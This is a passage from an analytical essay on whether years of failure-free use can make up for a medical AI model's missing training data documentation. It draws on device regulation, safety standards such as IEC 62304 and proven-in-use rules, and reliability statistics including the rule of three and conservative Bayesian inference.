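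The committee concluded that the route could not become a real test of safety while it relied on equivalence to any previously cleared device. Experience with the devices did not make up for this, because monitoring after sale was too weak to support confident conclusions.

The committee did not claim that any cleared device was unsafe, and it saw no public health crisis. It also accepted that the continued use of older moderate-risk devices gave "at least a level of confidence" in them. This concession is a problem for the view that nothing can replace documentation. The committee gave experience with the devices limited weight largely because nobody had collected the data properly, so a well-kept deployment record might have counted for more.

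It recommended that Congress replace the 510(k) route with a new system that requires evidence of safety before sale and proper monitoring afterwards. The FDA would first gather the information needed to design that system. One possible starting point was a modified version of the De Novo route, which relies on evidence about the device itself.

The FDA rejected the committee's main recommendation on the day it was published, July 29, 2011, preferring to improve the existing route, according to BioCentury's *FDA rejects IOM device recommendation* (2011). Jeffrey Shuren, head of the FDA's device centre, said in BioSpace's *FDA to Seek Public Comment on IOM Recommendations* that many of the findings matched changes already under way. CIToday's *Institute of Medicine Report Calls for Replacement of FDA 510k Process* reported that the FDA also noted a new system might need legislation. The committee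 had made its recommendation easier to reject by admitting that the information needed to design a replacement was not yet available.

### When the documentation itself fails

Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) presented the discovery of these images in LAION-5B as an extreme example of developers not having or sharing clear records. LAION-5B is an odd example, because LAION had documented it unusually well. In an appendix to *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the collection, LAION answered 59 standard questions about it. LAION disclosed that the collection contained sexually explicit and racist material, that nobody had notified the people in the images, and that it did not own the copyright. It strongly advised against using the collection in end products, but Stability AI used it for Stable Diffusion.

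The documentation was also wrong on an important point. Elsewhere in the appendix, LAION wrote that its safety tags removed almost all unsafe results, and that this gave confidence that a model trained on the data would not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. It also reported that a conference's ethics review had found no serious issues. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material before release but missed some.

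An assessor who read only the appendix would not have learned of the abuse images, which Thiel found by checking the data. People who hold the second view should therefore ask for access to the data as well as a description of it. LAION argues that open data sets are safer because anyone can inspect them. But access helps only if someone inspects the data. Anyone could browse 2.2 million of the Tiny Images on MIT's website, yet one of the creators told The Register in 2020 that the team should have screened them by hand.

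Accurate documentation can still omit an important detail. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled retinal scans. When the researchers replaced majority votes with labels that the same specialists had agreed on together, the model made 30% fewer errors. The description "three specialists labelled each image" would be true of both sets of labels, but it would omit how the specialists' judgments were combined.

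A well-documented model can also be unsafe. Knowing that 93.6% of the patients behind the kidney model were men does not make it more accurate for women. Someone still has to test it on women or restrict its use. If the lost records of the hospital's model were found and showed that it was trained only on adults, the safety officer would know not to rely on it for children. But she would still need the hospital's own results to find out how well it works on adults there.

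## The view that a record can compensate under conditions

Engineers who build medical devices, railways, cars and nuclear plants often have to decide whether to use a component whose development records are missing. Their standards let them count its history of use as part of the evidence, if that history meets certain conditions. The third view is that the safety officer could assess the hospital's model in the same way.

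### Software of unknown provenance

The main international standard for medical device software is IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 2006. Its term SOUP covers ready-made software that wasn't written specifically for a medical device, such as an operating system, and previously developed software without adequate records of its development process.

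A manufacturer can build SOUP into a device without reconstructing the software's history. According to *Legacy Software* (2017), a guide from the German consultancy Johner Institut, the manufacturer must specify what the component has to do and what it needs to work, identify it exactly, and keep checking market data, bug reports and release notes for safety problems. For example, a company that uses an old database in an infusion pump need not find out how its developers tested it, but must know which version it has and track the faults that other users discover.

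The hospital's X-ray model cannot be SOUP, because IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard, excludes complete medical device software systems from the term. Without this rule, a manufacturer that had lost its product's records could have declared the whole product SOUP. If the model's maker built it around another company's image-recognition network, that network might qualify as SOUP, but the product would still need its own records.

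### Legacy software

For complete products, the 2015 amendment created a separate category called legacy software. IEC defines it as medical device software that reached the market legally and is still on sale, but without enough objective evidence that its development complied with the current standard. Clause 4.4 lets the manufacturer work through these steps instead of repeating the whole development process:

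1. Assess reports of incidents and near misses since the software went on sale, and the risks of continuing to use it.
2. Compare the existing records with those that the standard requires, and list what is missing.
3. Judge how much each missing record would reduce the risk, and decide which ones to create.
4. Create them.
5. Write a justification for continuing to use that version of the software.

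The deployment record matters most when the manufacturer decides which records to create. Suppose an infusion pump has run for ten years with no dosing errors and a few complaints about a confusing menu. The manufacturer might reasonably skip a detailed design document for the pump's clock, but write down the requirements for the menu and test it again. Johner Institut explains that a manufacturer that finds no unacceptable risk then only has to justify its decision. However, the clause requires at least a record of tests on the complete software, even after ten faultless years.

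The relief also shrinks once the manufacturer wants to change the software, because the manufacturer must then follow the standard's normal maintenance process. That process can require an architecture, a design and several levels of testing, and Johner Institut wonders what advantage remains.

To qualify as legacy software, a product must have reached the market legally. Being old or undocumented is not enough. According to Johner Institut, manufacturers did not have to follow IEC 62304 for products that went on sale before March 2010. A product that first went on sale after that date without meeting the standard was not legal and cannot become legacy software. This partly answers the worry that accepting deployment records rewards companies for keeping no documentation.

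The hospital's model is only six years old, so the clause would not excuse gaps in its software records. IEC 62304 also does not require training data documentation. It requires records of matters such as software requirements, architecture and tests. The clause also addresses manufacturers, and the firm that bought the model's maker may have stopped selling the model. The safety officer can still borrow the method. She could collect every known error, list the missing training data documentation, and start with the gaps that matter most for her patients, such as the ages of the people in the training images.

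### How many hours count as proof

In other industries, engineers can argue from a component's recorded operating history that it is reliable enough, or "proven in use". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has a similar scale from ASIL A to ASIL D.

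| Standard | Level | Operating history |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 | 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | 300 million hours without a dangerous failure |
| EN 50129 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 | 1 million hours, with at least two years' experience |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | About 1.2 billion hours without an incident |

The SIL 1 and railway figures appear in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015). Schäbe works for TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, and Braband for Siemens. Each step up the SIL scale divides the permitted failure rate by ten, so the same calculation requires ten times as many hours, reaching 300 million for SIL 4. For cars, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a limit of one incident per billion hours for ASIL D and ten for ASIL C. At the 70% confidence that ISO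 26262 accepts, showing that a component meets the ASIL D limit takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take a little over three years to accumulate those hours.

The railway figure of one million hours looks far too low by comparison. A SIL 4 function must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and one million hours cannot show that. Schäbe and Braband note that EN 50129 gives its recommendation without explanation. However, the recommendation also includes experience with different equipment, a safety analysis and detailed documentation of even minor changes, so the hours are probably meant to support other evidence. Schäbe and Braband also report that engineers disputed the statistical annex behind the IEC 61508 figures and that it was under revision in 2015.

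The hospital has 300,000 readings, but six years of uninterrupted running is only about 53,000 hours, well short of the figure for SIL 1. Six hospitals that had each run the same version for six years could together document more than 300,000 hours, but only if all six had kept usable records. Hours are an awkward unit for a model that does nothing between images, and a count of readings may describe its exposure better.

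Proven in use is an unusual route even in the car industry. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that a manufacturer may bypass the standard's development process only in exceptional cases. Under a separate grandfathering rule, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012) exempts systems that were in production or development before the standard came out, regardless of their operating hours, and only later modifications have to comply.

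### Why a history of use can be evidence at all

Metal parts wear out and break at unpredictable times, but software does not wear out, and a program without any random element responds to the same sequence of inputs the same way every time. It is therefore not obvious how a history of use could reveal anything about a program's chance of failing.

Schäbe and Braband answer that the inputs vary even though the software does not. Suppose someone could list every possible sequence of inputs and mark the ones that the software handles wrongly. The marked sequences would not change during use. In daily use, sequences occur more or less at random, and the software fails whenever a marked one occurs. If marked sequences occur rarely, different faults show up independently, and the mix of inputs stays the same, failures follow what statisticians call a Poisson process, which means they occur at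 random moments but at a constant average rate. A long period without failures is then evidence that the rate is low.

This reasoning applies whether a programmer wrote the software's rules or a learning algorithm produced them. A trained X-ray model with fixed parameters also gets some possible images right and others wrong. This is a good argument for extending "proven in use" to AI.

Some of the assumptions are harder to satisfy, though. Image-reading models make mistakes routinely. If the hospital sees 100 collapsed lungs a year and the model recognises 95% of them, it misses about five a year. The safety officer could count only the misses that led to harm because the radiologist reached the image too late. But the record would then reflect the model and the radiologist together, and it might not apply if the hospital became short of radiologists. Failures may also come in clusters,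 because a single cause, such as a changed scanner setting, could make the model misread every image on the same morning.

Schäbe and Braband derive three requirements for the record:

- The component must have worked in typical conditions, and the units and environments that contribute to the record must be similar to each other.
- It must be possible to observe every failure, and someone must have recorded them all.
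- Someone must have recorded all time in use, including when a unit was out of service or no longer in use.

They point out that any good statistical sample must meet the same requirements. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996 with software reused from Ariane 4, did not meet similar conditions. The second and third requirements are easy to underestimate. A supplier may know that it sold 200 copies of a model and received two complaints, but not that 150 buyers switched the model off after a month.

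Schäbe and Braband add that a component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component. This creates an awkward incentive to leave minor faults alone, because a company that repairs one may lose its record. But AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the US edition of IEC 62304, explains that many incidents are related to service or maintenance, including inappropriate updates and upgrades.

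The word "usually" leaves some room for small changes. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions a three-line repair affects and argue that the record still holds for the others. Retraining an AI model, however, can alter all its parameters at once. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) conclude in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that engineers cannot analyse the effects of retraining in fine detail, so they have to validate the whole system again.

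### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities accept a standard called DO-178C for aircraft software. It normally requires extensive evidence from every stage of development, but a developer can ask for credit for "product service history" where some of that evidence is missing. The authority considers whether the developer controlled the versions, how well users reported problems, how closely the earlier use resembles the planned one, and how many errors were found. DO-178C sets no universal number of hours of service, so the developer has to propose an amount and justify it.

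An engineer can still read the instructions of an undocumented flight program and work out what it will do if a sensor fails, but this is much harder with a neural network. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, railway and car industries, observes that machine learning components get their behaviour from data, while conventional components get theirs from instructions. Losing an AI model's training data documentation is therefore worse than losing a conventional program's design notes. If the safety officer applies the rules for conventional software to an AI model, she has less other evidence to combine with the deployment record.

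### Ordinary parts in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants face a similar problem with physical parts. A part with a safety function should normally come from a manufacturer with a nuclear quality assurance programme. If no such part is available, the plant can buy an ordinary commercial one and put it through a process called dedication. *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*, 2023 guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for its inspectors, describes dedication as a way to get reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function.

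Engineers first identify the part's critical characteristics, the ones it needs in order to do its job. For a relay, an electrically operated switch, these might include the voltage at which it switches, how fast it does so, and whether it still works during an earthquake. The engineers then verify the characteristics by one or more of four methods:

- They test and inspect the part after delivery.
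- They survey the supplier's quality controls.
- They watch the manufacture or testing at the supplier's site.
- They examine the documented performance record of the supplier or the part.

The performance record is the closest equivalent to a deployment record, and the NRC advises combining it with at least one of the other methods. Its older advice, in *Actions to Improve the Detection of Counterfeit and Fraudulently Marketed Products* (1989), allowed a plant to rely on a performance record alone if two conditions held. The record had to rest on industry-wide data that applied directly to the part's critical characteristics and intended safety use. An audit also had to confirm that the manufacturer properly controlled changes to the design, manufacturing process and materials.

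The NRC wrote the letter because plants had installed parts that were not what the suppliers claimed, and it listed several notices about defective refurbished circuit breakers. It considers part numbers and certificates alone insufficient evidence of a part's quality. A genuine breaker's good history is no evidence about a refurbished one in the same casing. Someone could make the same mistake with an AI product by treating one version's record as evidence about another version with the same brand name.

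NRC's *Generic Letter 91-05* describes several failures that inspectors found in the plants' dedication programmes. The agency had paused some inspections and enforcement in March 1990 to give plants time to understand and apply the industry's guidance. A hospital new to this work could expect at least as much difficulty.

A guideline for digital equipment from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, also combines a careful review of operating experience with testing, analysis and assessments of the supplier.

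Dedication is a useful model for the hospital because engineers verify each characteristic separately. One critical characteristic of the X-ray model might be how often it detects a collapsed lung in adults, and another how often it does so in children. The deployment record might be good evidence about adults, but the hospital would need new tests for children.

### How much of one thing makes up for another

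The idea of compensation appears most directly in British nuclear regulation. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that a case for safety software has two parts. "Production excellence" is evidence that the developers followed good practice from specification to final tests. "Independent confidence-building" is an assessment of the finished system by people who did not develop it. If the evidence of production excellence has weaknesses, the operator must carry out compensating activities that target those particular weaknesses.

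On this view, a deployment record can compensate only for gaps that it provides evidence about. If nobody knows whether an X-ray model's training images included small children, another 100,000 readings of adults do not address the gap, but a test on 500 images of children might.

ONR also notes that the guidance does not specify what each part of the case should establish, which makes it hard to judge how serious a given gap is. The report found too little theory connecting particular engineering techniques to the properties of the finished system. It also noted that nobody had explicitly validated the standards, which were based on experience with earlier kinds of system. AI adds to the difficulty, because a model that reads images has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check it completely. People who hold the third view therefore have no established rule for how many years of use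 make up for a missing description of the training data.

### The conditions for an AI model

The existing practices have enough in common to suggest five conditions.

| Condition | Basis in existing practice | For an AI model | For the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Schäbe and Braband usually treat a repaired component as a new one | The parameters, surrounding software and settings have stayed the same | Check the update log and count only readings since the last relevant change |
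| Known operational profile | A proven-in-use record must come from typical, similar conditions | The owner knows which kinds of input occurred and how often | Count images by age, scanner and disease |
| Complete failure reporting | Proven in use requires a record of every failure | Someone checks the output against the truth, even without a complaint | Compare readings with patients' later diagnoses |
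| Enough exposure | The standards demand more hours at higher safety levels | Each important group of inputs has had enough use | Set a target for each patient group, as well as for the total |
| Limited consequence | SIL and ASIL grades depend on the risk | Another safeguard catches errors before they cause serious harm | Confirm that a radiologist still reads every image in time |

It is easiest to confirm that a model has not changed when its owner keeps it on its own computers. A hospital that does this can compare the model file with an old backup and see whether any parameter has changed. A company that uses a model over the internet often cannot do this, because the provider may change the model, its instructions or its filters without changing the name. It would need a contract that requires the provider to keep one version available and announce changes. Even when a local model is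 unchanged, new scanner software can alter the images it receives.

A narrow system's operational profile is much easier to describe than a general one's. Chest X-rays vary by patient, scanner and disease, and a hospital's computers already store most of this information. People ask a chatbot for recipes, legal advice and code, and they may later use it for something nobody listed. A record of ten million conversations could still be weak evidence about medical questions if only a few thousand of them were medical.

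Most existing deployment records probably fall short on complete failure reporting, because they omit errors that nobody notices. The hospital can calculate the necessary exposure for each patient group from its safety target. A fault that occurs only under unusual conditions, as in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, can also go undetected through many ordinary uses.

Unlike the other conditions, limited consequence reduces how much the record has to prove. Morikawa and Matsubara describe a design in which a separate monitor checks the AI component's output and stops it or substitutes a safe value when something goes wrong. If the monitor is independent enough, engineers can treat the AI component as not safety-related, and the monitor has to meet the safety requirement instead. The hospital's radiologist is only a partial monitor. She eventually reads every image, but a patient with a collapsed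 lung may have to wait, and after years of reliable sorting she may look less carefully at images the model did not mark.

Meeting one condition very well cannot make up for failing another completely. A million readings are of little use if nobody knows which version produced them. The hospital also needs documentation, including logs of versions, patients and errors, to show that it meets the conditions. If it never kept these, it has neither the training data documentation nor a proper deployment record to replace it. It could start a record now, but would have to wait for the evidence to accumulate.

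This approach permits less than the view that a long record is enough, and one hospital could not simply copy another's conclusion. The safety officer might conclude, for example, that one version of the model is acceptable for adults scanned on the hospital's two current machines, as long as a radiologist reads every image the same day.

### Early proposals for AI, and the newer standards

*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) considers applying some of these rules to AI by treating machine learning models from outside suppliers as SOUP, and proposes practical ways to manage the added complexity. The comparison is natural because a device maker that buys a trained model often knows as little about its development as it would about an old database's. But SOUP rules depend heavily on watching for published faults. Other users' reports are less helpful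 for a model because its errors may appear only with one hospital's patients, whereas a database bug is the same for every customer.

Morikawa and Matsubara considered proven in use as one of five ways to fit machine learning into existing safety standards. They roughly scored each approach for cost and difficulty, where a lower total is better. Proven in use and measuring the rate of dangerous failures each scored 5, a separate monitor and an assessed development process each scored 7, and three or more redundant models scored 11. The scores are the researchers' own judgement and are not based on a trial with a real product.

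Despite its low total, proven in use received the worst possible mark for work after retraining, because it does not allow retraining at all. The software must stay bit-for-bit identical, and developers need a year or more of records before they can make the argument. Morikawa and Matsubara preferred measured failure rates and a well-documented development process. They are surely right for a company that improves its model every few months, but the restriction matters much less to the hospital, because no engineers are left to retrain its model.

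Newer standards for AI concentrate on the data. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. Developers must define how they gather, create, check, manage and maintain their data sets, analyse how shortcomings in the data could make the system unsafe, and link the data requirements to the AI safety requirements. None of the data requirements that Hawkins lists allows a developer to substitute years of use for meeting it.

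The example does make some use of past deployment. When developers revise the data set, they have to take account of shortcomings they observed after deployment. The testers also add images of conditions that earlier automated vehicles found difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The engineers start from a neural network that an autonomous truck had used before, because they consider the driving scenes similar enough. Hawkins does not describe the data behind the truck's network. The engineers then train the new model on data that they have checked against written requirements, and test it separately, so the truck's history saves time and computing costs but does not serve as proof of safety.

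Aviation is moving in the same direction. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers for "learning assurance", which includes documented requirements for the data and evidence that the data meet them. Developers starting a project now can keep these records as they go, but the guidance helps the owner of an older model much less if its records are already gone.

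## How much safety a failure-free record proves

Suppose the hospital's record meets the other conditions: it covers one version of the model and the same kinds of patient throughout, and someone would have noticed any harm. The safety officer still needs to know how low a failure rate 300,000 failure-free readings support. The answer is simple if the readings are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of the next.

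### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system fails in a single use. The chance that it works is 1 − p, and the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses (p = 0.001) therefore has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 uses without a failure, and a less reliable system has an even smaller chance.

To find the limit for any number of uses, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

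n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n independent uses without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7 at 95% confidence, so a claim of one in 1,000 needs about 4,700 uses instead of 3,000.

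For the hospital, 300,000 clean readings support a harm rate of at most one in 100,000. At 50,000 X-rays a year, that could still mean one harmed patient every two years. The bound is much weaker for small groups of patients. If 1% of the patients have a rare lung disease, the record contains only 3,000 readings of their X-rays, which support a harm rate of at most one in 1,000 for that group.

The probability that a system with a clean record is safe can be far below the 95% confidence level. Suppose 990 of 1,000 systems fail on average once in 1,000 uses, and the other ten never fail. After 3,000 uses each, about 50 of the 990 will have a clean record by luck. Someone who picks at random from the systems with clean records then has about a one in six chance of getting one that never fails. Calculating that chance requires knowing how common good systems were to begin with, which the rule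 of three does not include.

### When failures must be extremely rare

The rule of three is practical for a target of one in 1,000, but some industries need far lower failure rates. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why this is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

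If an assessor has only a clean record to go on and starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. For a 50% chance of another billion clean hours, the system must already have run for a billion hours without failing, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

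Running many copies of a system shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data on six experimental programs and estimated that, for one of them, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target failure rate, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

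Self-driving cars present the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that they match that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

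| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone. Waymo's own safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles, so the 275 million miles without a death no longer look so remote, but the billions of miles still do.

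Common failures take far fewer uses to measure than rare ones, as the columns for injuries and crashes suggest. The safety officer could therefore measure how often the model misses a collapsed lung, which happens several times a year, instead of waiting for deaths. She would then need a separate argument about how often a miss leads to serious harm.

In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, so no single limit applies to all software. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But the longer the test, the more its value depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

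### Adding what was known beforehand

An assessor who has other evidence can combine it with the record using Bayesian statistics. She uses that evidence to choose a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates it with the record. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. An engineer may have grounds for being 80% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but no grounds for dividing the remaining 20% among the worse rates. When the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on how she divides that 20%.

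Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced a way around this, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states only what she can defend, and then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with that and with the record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the idea to self-driving cars. Their version needs three numbers:

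- p, the target: the highest failure rate that is acceptable.
- ε, the engineering goal: a stricter rate that the developers tried to achieve.
- θ, the prior confidence: the probability, judged before looking at the record, that the system meets the engineering goal.

The worst case is the one an opponent would choose if they accepted these numbers but wanted the system to look as bad as possible. The opponent must place a probability of θ on failure rates at or below ε. Lower failure rates make a clean record more likely, so the opponent places all of θ at ε itself, where the record helps the system least. The remaining 1 − θ must go on rates above ε. The opponent avoids rates between ε and p because they would meet the target, and rates far above p because even a fairly short clean record would make them implausible. The opponent therefore places the remaining probability just above p,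 where the system misses the target but is still as likely as possible to produce a clean record.

That leaves two possibilities. Either the failure rate is ε, and n clean uses had a chance of (1 − ε)ⁿ, or it is just above p, and they had a chance of almost exactly (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each by its prior probability gives the lowest confidence that the system meets the target:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

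Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 uses, the engineering goal is one in 10,000, and the assessor wants to be 99% confident that the system meets the target.

| Prior confidence θ | Clean uses needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 3,600 |
| 0.1 | About 7,500 |
| 0.01 | About 10,200 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Each clean use multiplies the odds in the system's favour by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. With θ at 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to reach 99 to 1, an 891-fold increase that takes about 7,500 clean uses. If θ is zero, the odds start at zero and stay there. The opponent can then place all the probability on failure rates just above the target, and a system that fails slightly too often looks the same as one that is barely good enough, however long the record.

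A longer record can therefore make up for weak evidence about how developers built a system, but in this worst-case analysis it cannot make up for having no such evidence. Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of failure-free use supports a failure rate below the engineering goal, ε, because the assessor never gave a reason to believe in a lower one.

For cars, they set the target at the human death rate and the engineering goal at a hundredth of it. An assessor who was already 90% confident that a car met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it met the target. One who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million, from the usual calculation, is therefore too high for a well-supported design and too low for a poorly supported one.

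If the uses are independent, even a tiny θ above zero can be enough. With θ at one in a million, the example above needs only about 20,400 clean uses, and the hospital has 300,000. An assessor who needs so little prior confidence hardly seems to need the lost training data documentation. But a tiny θ is no longer enough once the assessor doubts that the uses are independent.

### What could justify prior confidence

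Training data documentation is only one possible source of prior confidence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) list successful use in other settings, engineers' analysis of the correctness of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process, including the team's expertise. Zhao and colleagues add simulation results and checks of the safety subsystems around an AI component.

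Safety subsystems are probably the most useful of these for an undocumented model. A self-driving car may have a simple, separate system for stopping the car, which engineers can check with conventional methods even if they cannot check the neural network. Similarly, the hospital could add a timer that moves any X-ray to the front of the queue after an hour, however the model ranked it. An engineer could read and test those few lines of code in an afternoon. This would justify some confidence that a misjudged image does not wait all day, even if nothing is known about the training images, but it would not help a patient whose radiologist also misses the tumour.

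The history of similar products can also help. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method whose n products have all succeeded. If the assessor starts with no view about how often the method works, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. However, the formula gives 50% before the first product, which is generous for an unknown company. It also applies only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

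A mathematical proof that a program has some property can also raise θ, but people make mistakes in proofs, and the description of the system and its surroundings that a proof relies on may be wrong. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. A similar lack of data makes it hard to say how much training data documentation should raise θ. Finding out would require comparing the failure rates of many well-documented and poorly documented systems.

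The assessor must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the safety officer is 80% confident because of the hospital's six clean years, she cannot use that 80% as her prior confidence and then count the 300,000 readings from those years as further evidence.

### Is the worst case too strict?

Nobody really believes that a system's failure rate is either exactly one in 10,000 or slightly above one in 1,000. A critic can reasonably ask why the beliefs of an imaginary opponent should determine whether a hospital may use a helpful model.

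Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are only the few statements she was willing to defend, and that the odd distribution is the least favourable one that fits them. If she can defend more statements, the worst case becomes less severe, and with enough detail it approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer. For example, if the assessor with θ at 0.01 can also justify a 50% chance that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000, she needs about 8,300 clean uses instead of 10,200.

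Many analysts instead treat every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives 99% confidence in the example after about 4,600 clean uses. But this prior puts nearly all its probability on rates so high that a few hundred clean uses would rule them out, such as one failure in five. It puts very little on rates just above the target, which are the hardest to rule out with a clean record. It also implies a θ of 0.0001. With that θ, CBI requires about 15,300 uses, or 10,700 more, because it does not assume that a bad system would fail often enough to be obvious.

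This drawback seems acceptable for an aircraft or a reactor, where a mistaken approval could kill many people. It is harder to defend for the hospital's model if withdrawing the model would delay urgent cases. The safety officer could reasonably calculate both answers and see whether her decision changes. With 300,000 readings, her decision would stay the same as long as the readings are independent.

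Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can still mislead if it is used carelessly. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case distribution depends on the question. The distribution that gives the lowest confidence that a target has been met is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, so using the first to estimate the worst-case expected failure rate gives a result that is too optimistic.

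### When uses are not independent

Failures often come in groups. A car that misjudges wet roads, for example, may make several mistakes in the same storm. A system can also have a long run of successes because it happens to get only easy cases.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) extends CBI to correlated tests. Its model has one number for the overall chance of failure and another for the chance that a failure follows a failure. If the second number is higher than the first, results tend to repeat. In the extreme case, every later use has the same result as the first. Such a system is about as likely to have a clean record after a million uses as after ten, so the extra uses provide almost no information.

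In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If she has some doubt that the tests are independent, her conservative confidence first rises and then falls as failure-free tests accumulate.

A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose that, in the earlier example with θ at 0.8, there is a 1% chance that the system misses its target but would still produce a clean record, perhaps because the test cases are all easy or the person checking the answers overlooks errors. Confidence reaches about 98% after 5,000 clean uses but never gets to 99%. It falls to 92% after 20,000 clean uses and to 35% after 50,000.

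The reason is that, in the worst case, even a good system fails once in 10,000 uses, so it should have failed about five times in 50,000. If the record shows no failures, a problem with the test becomes the more likely explanation. Salako and Zhao call such testing futile unless the assessor has other evidence to rule that explanation out.

The system's failure rate may be much lower than one in 10,000, but the assessor in this example had no evidence of that. Salako and Zhao found that more clean tests never reduce her confidence if she has grounds to believe that the software might contain no faults at all, as with a very simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant. Her confidence may still level off below certainty. This exception doesn't apply to a model that reads X-rays, because everybody knows that it makes some mistakes.

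This also answers the objection that a one-in-a-million θ is enough. In the simplified example, confidence cannot rise above roughly θ divided by the sum of θ and the doubt, however long the clean record. If the doubt is 1%, that ceiling is about 99% when θ is 0.8, 50% when θ is 0.01, and about 0.01% when θ is one in a million. Evidence about how a system was built therefore matters more than it does in the independent version of the calculation. So does evidence that reduces the doubt, such as proof that staff catch errors when they occur.

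A small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken what a failure-free record proves. In another of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, she can be 99% confident that the system fails less than about once in 21,000 demands. If she thinks there is a 0.35% chance that results tend to repeat, she can claim only that it fails less than once in ten demands.

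A few failures can make a deployment record more useful as evidence. If a system fails occasionally and works in between, its results cannot all be copies of one another, so a long clean run afterwards becomes informative again. The hospital might therefore trust a log with three minor errors more than one with none, although each failure also increases the number of clean uses needed.

In Salako and Zhao's simple model, each result depends only on the one before it, and the strength of that dependence never changes. A real hospital, however, may have more failures for a month after a software update. Salako and Zhao recommend judging case by case whether assuming independence does any harm.

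### A billion conversations

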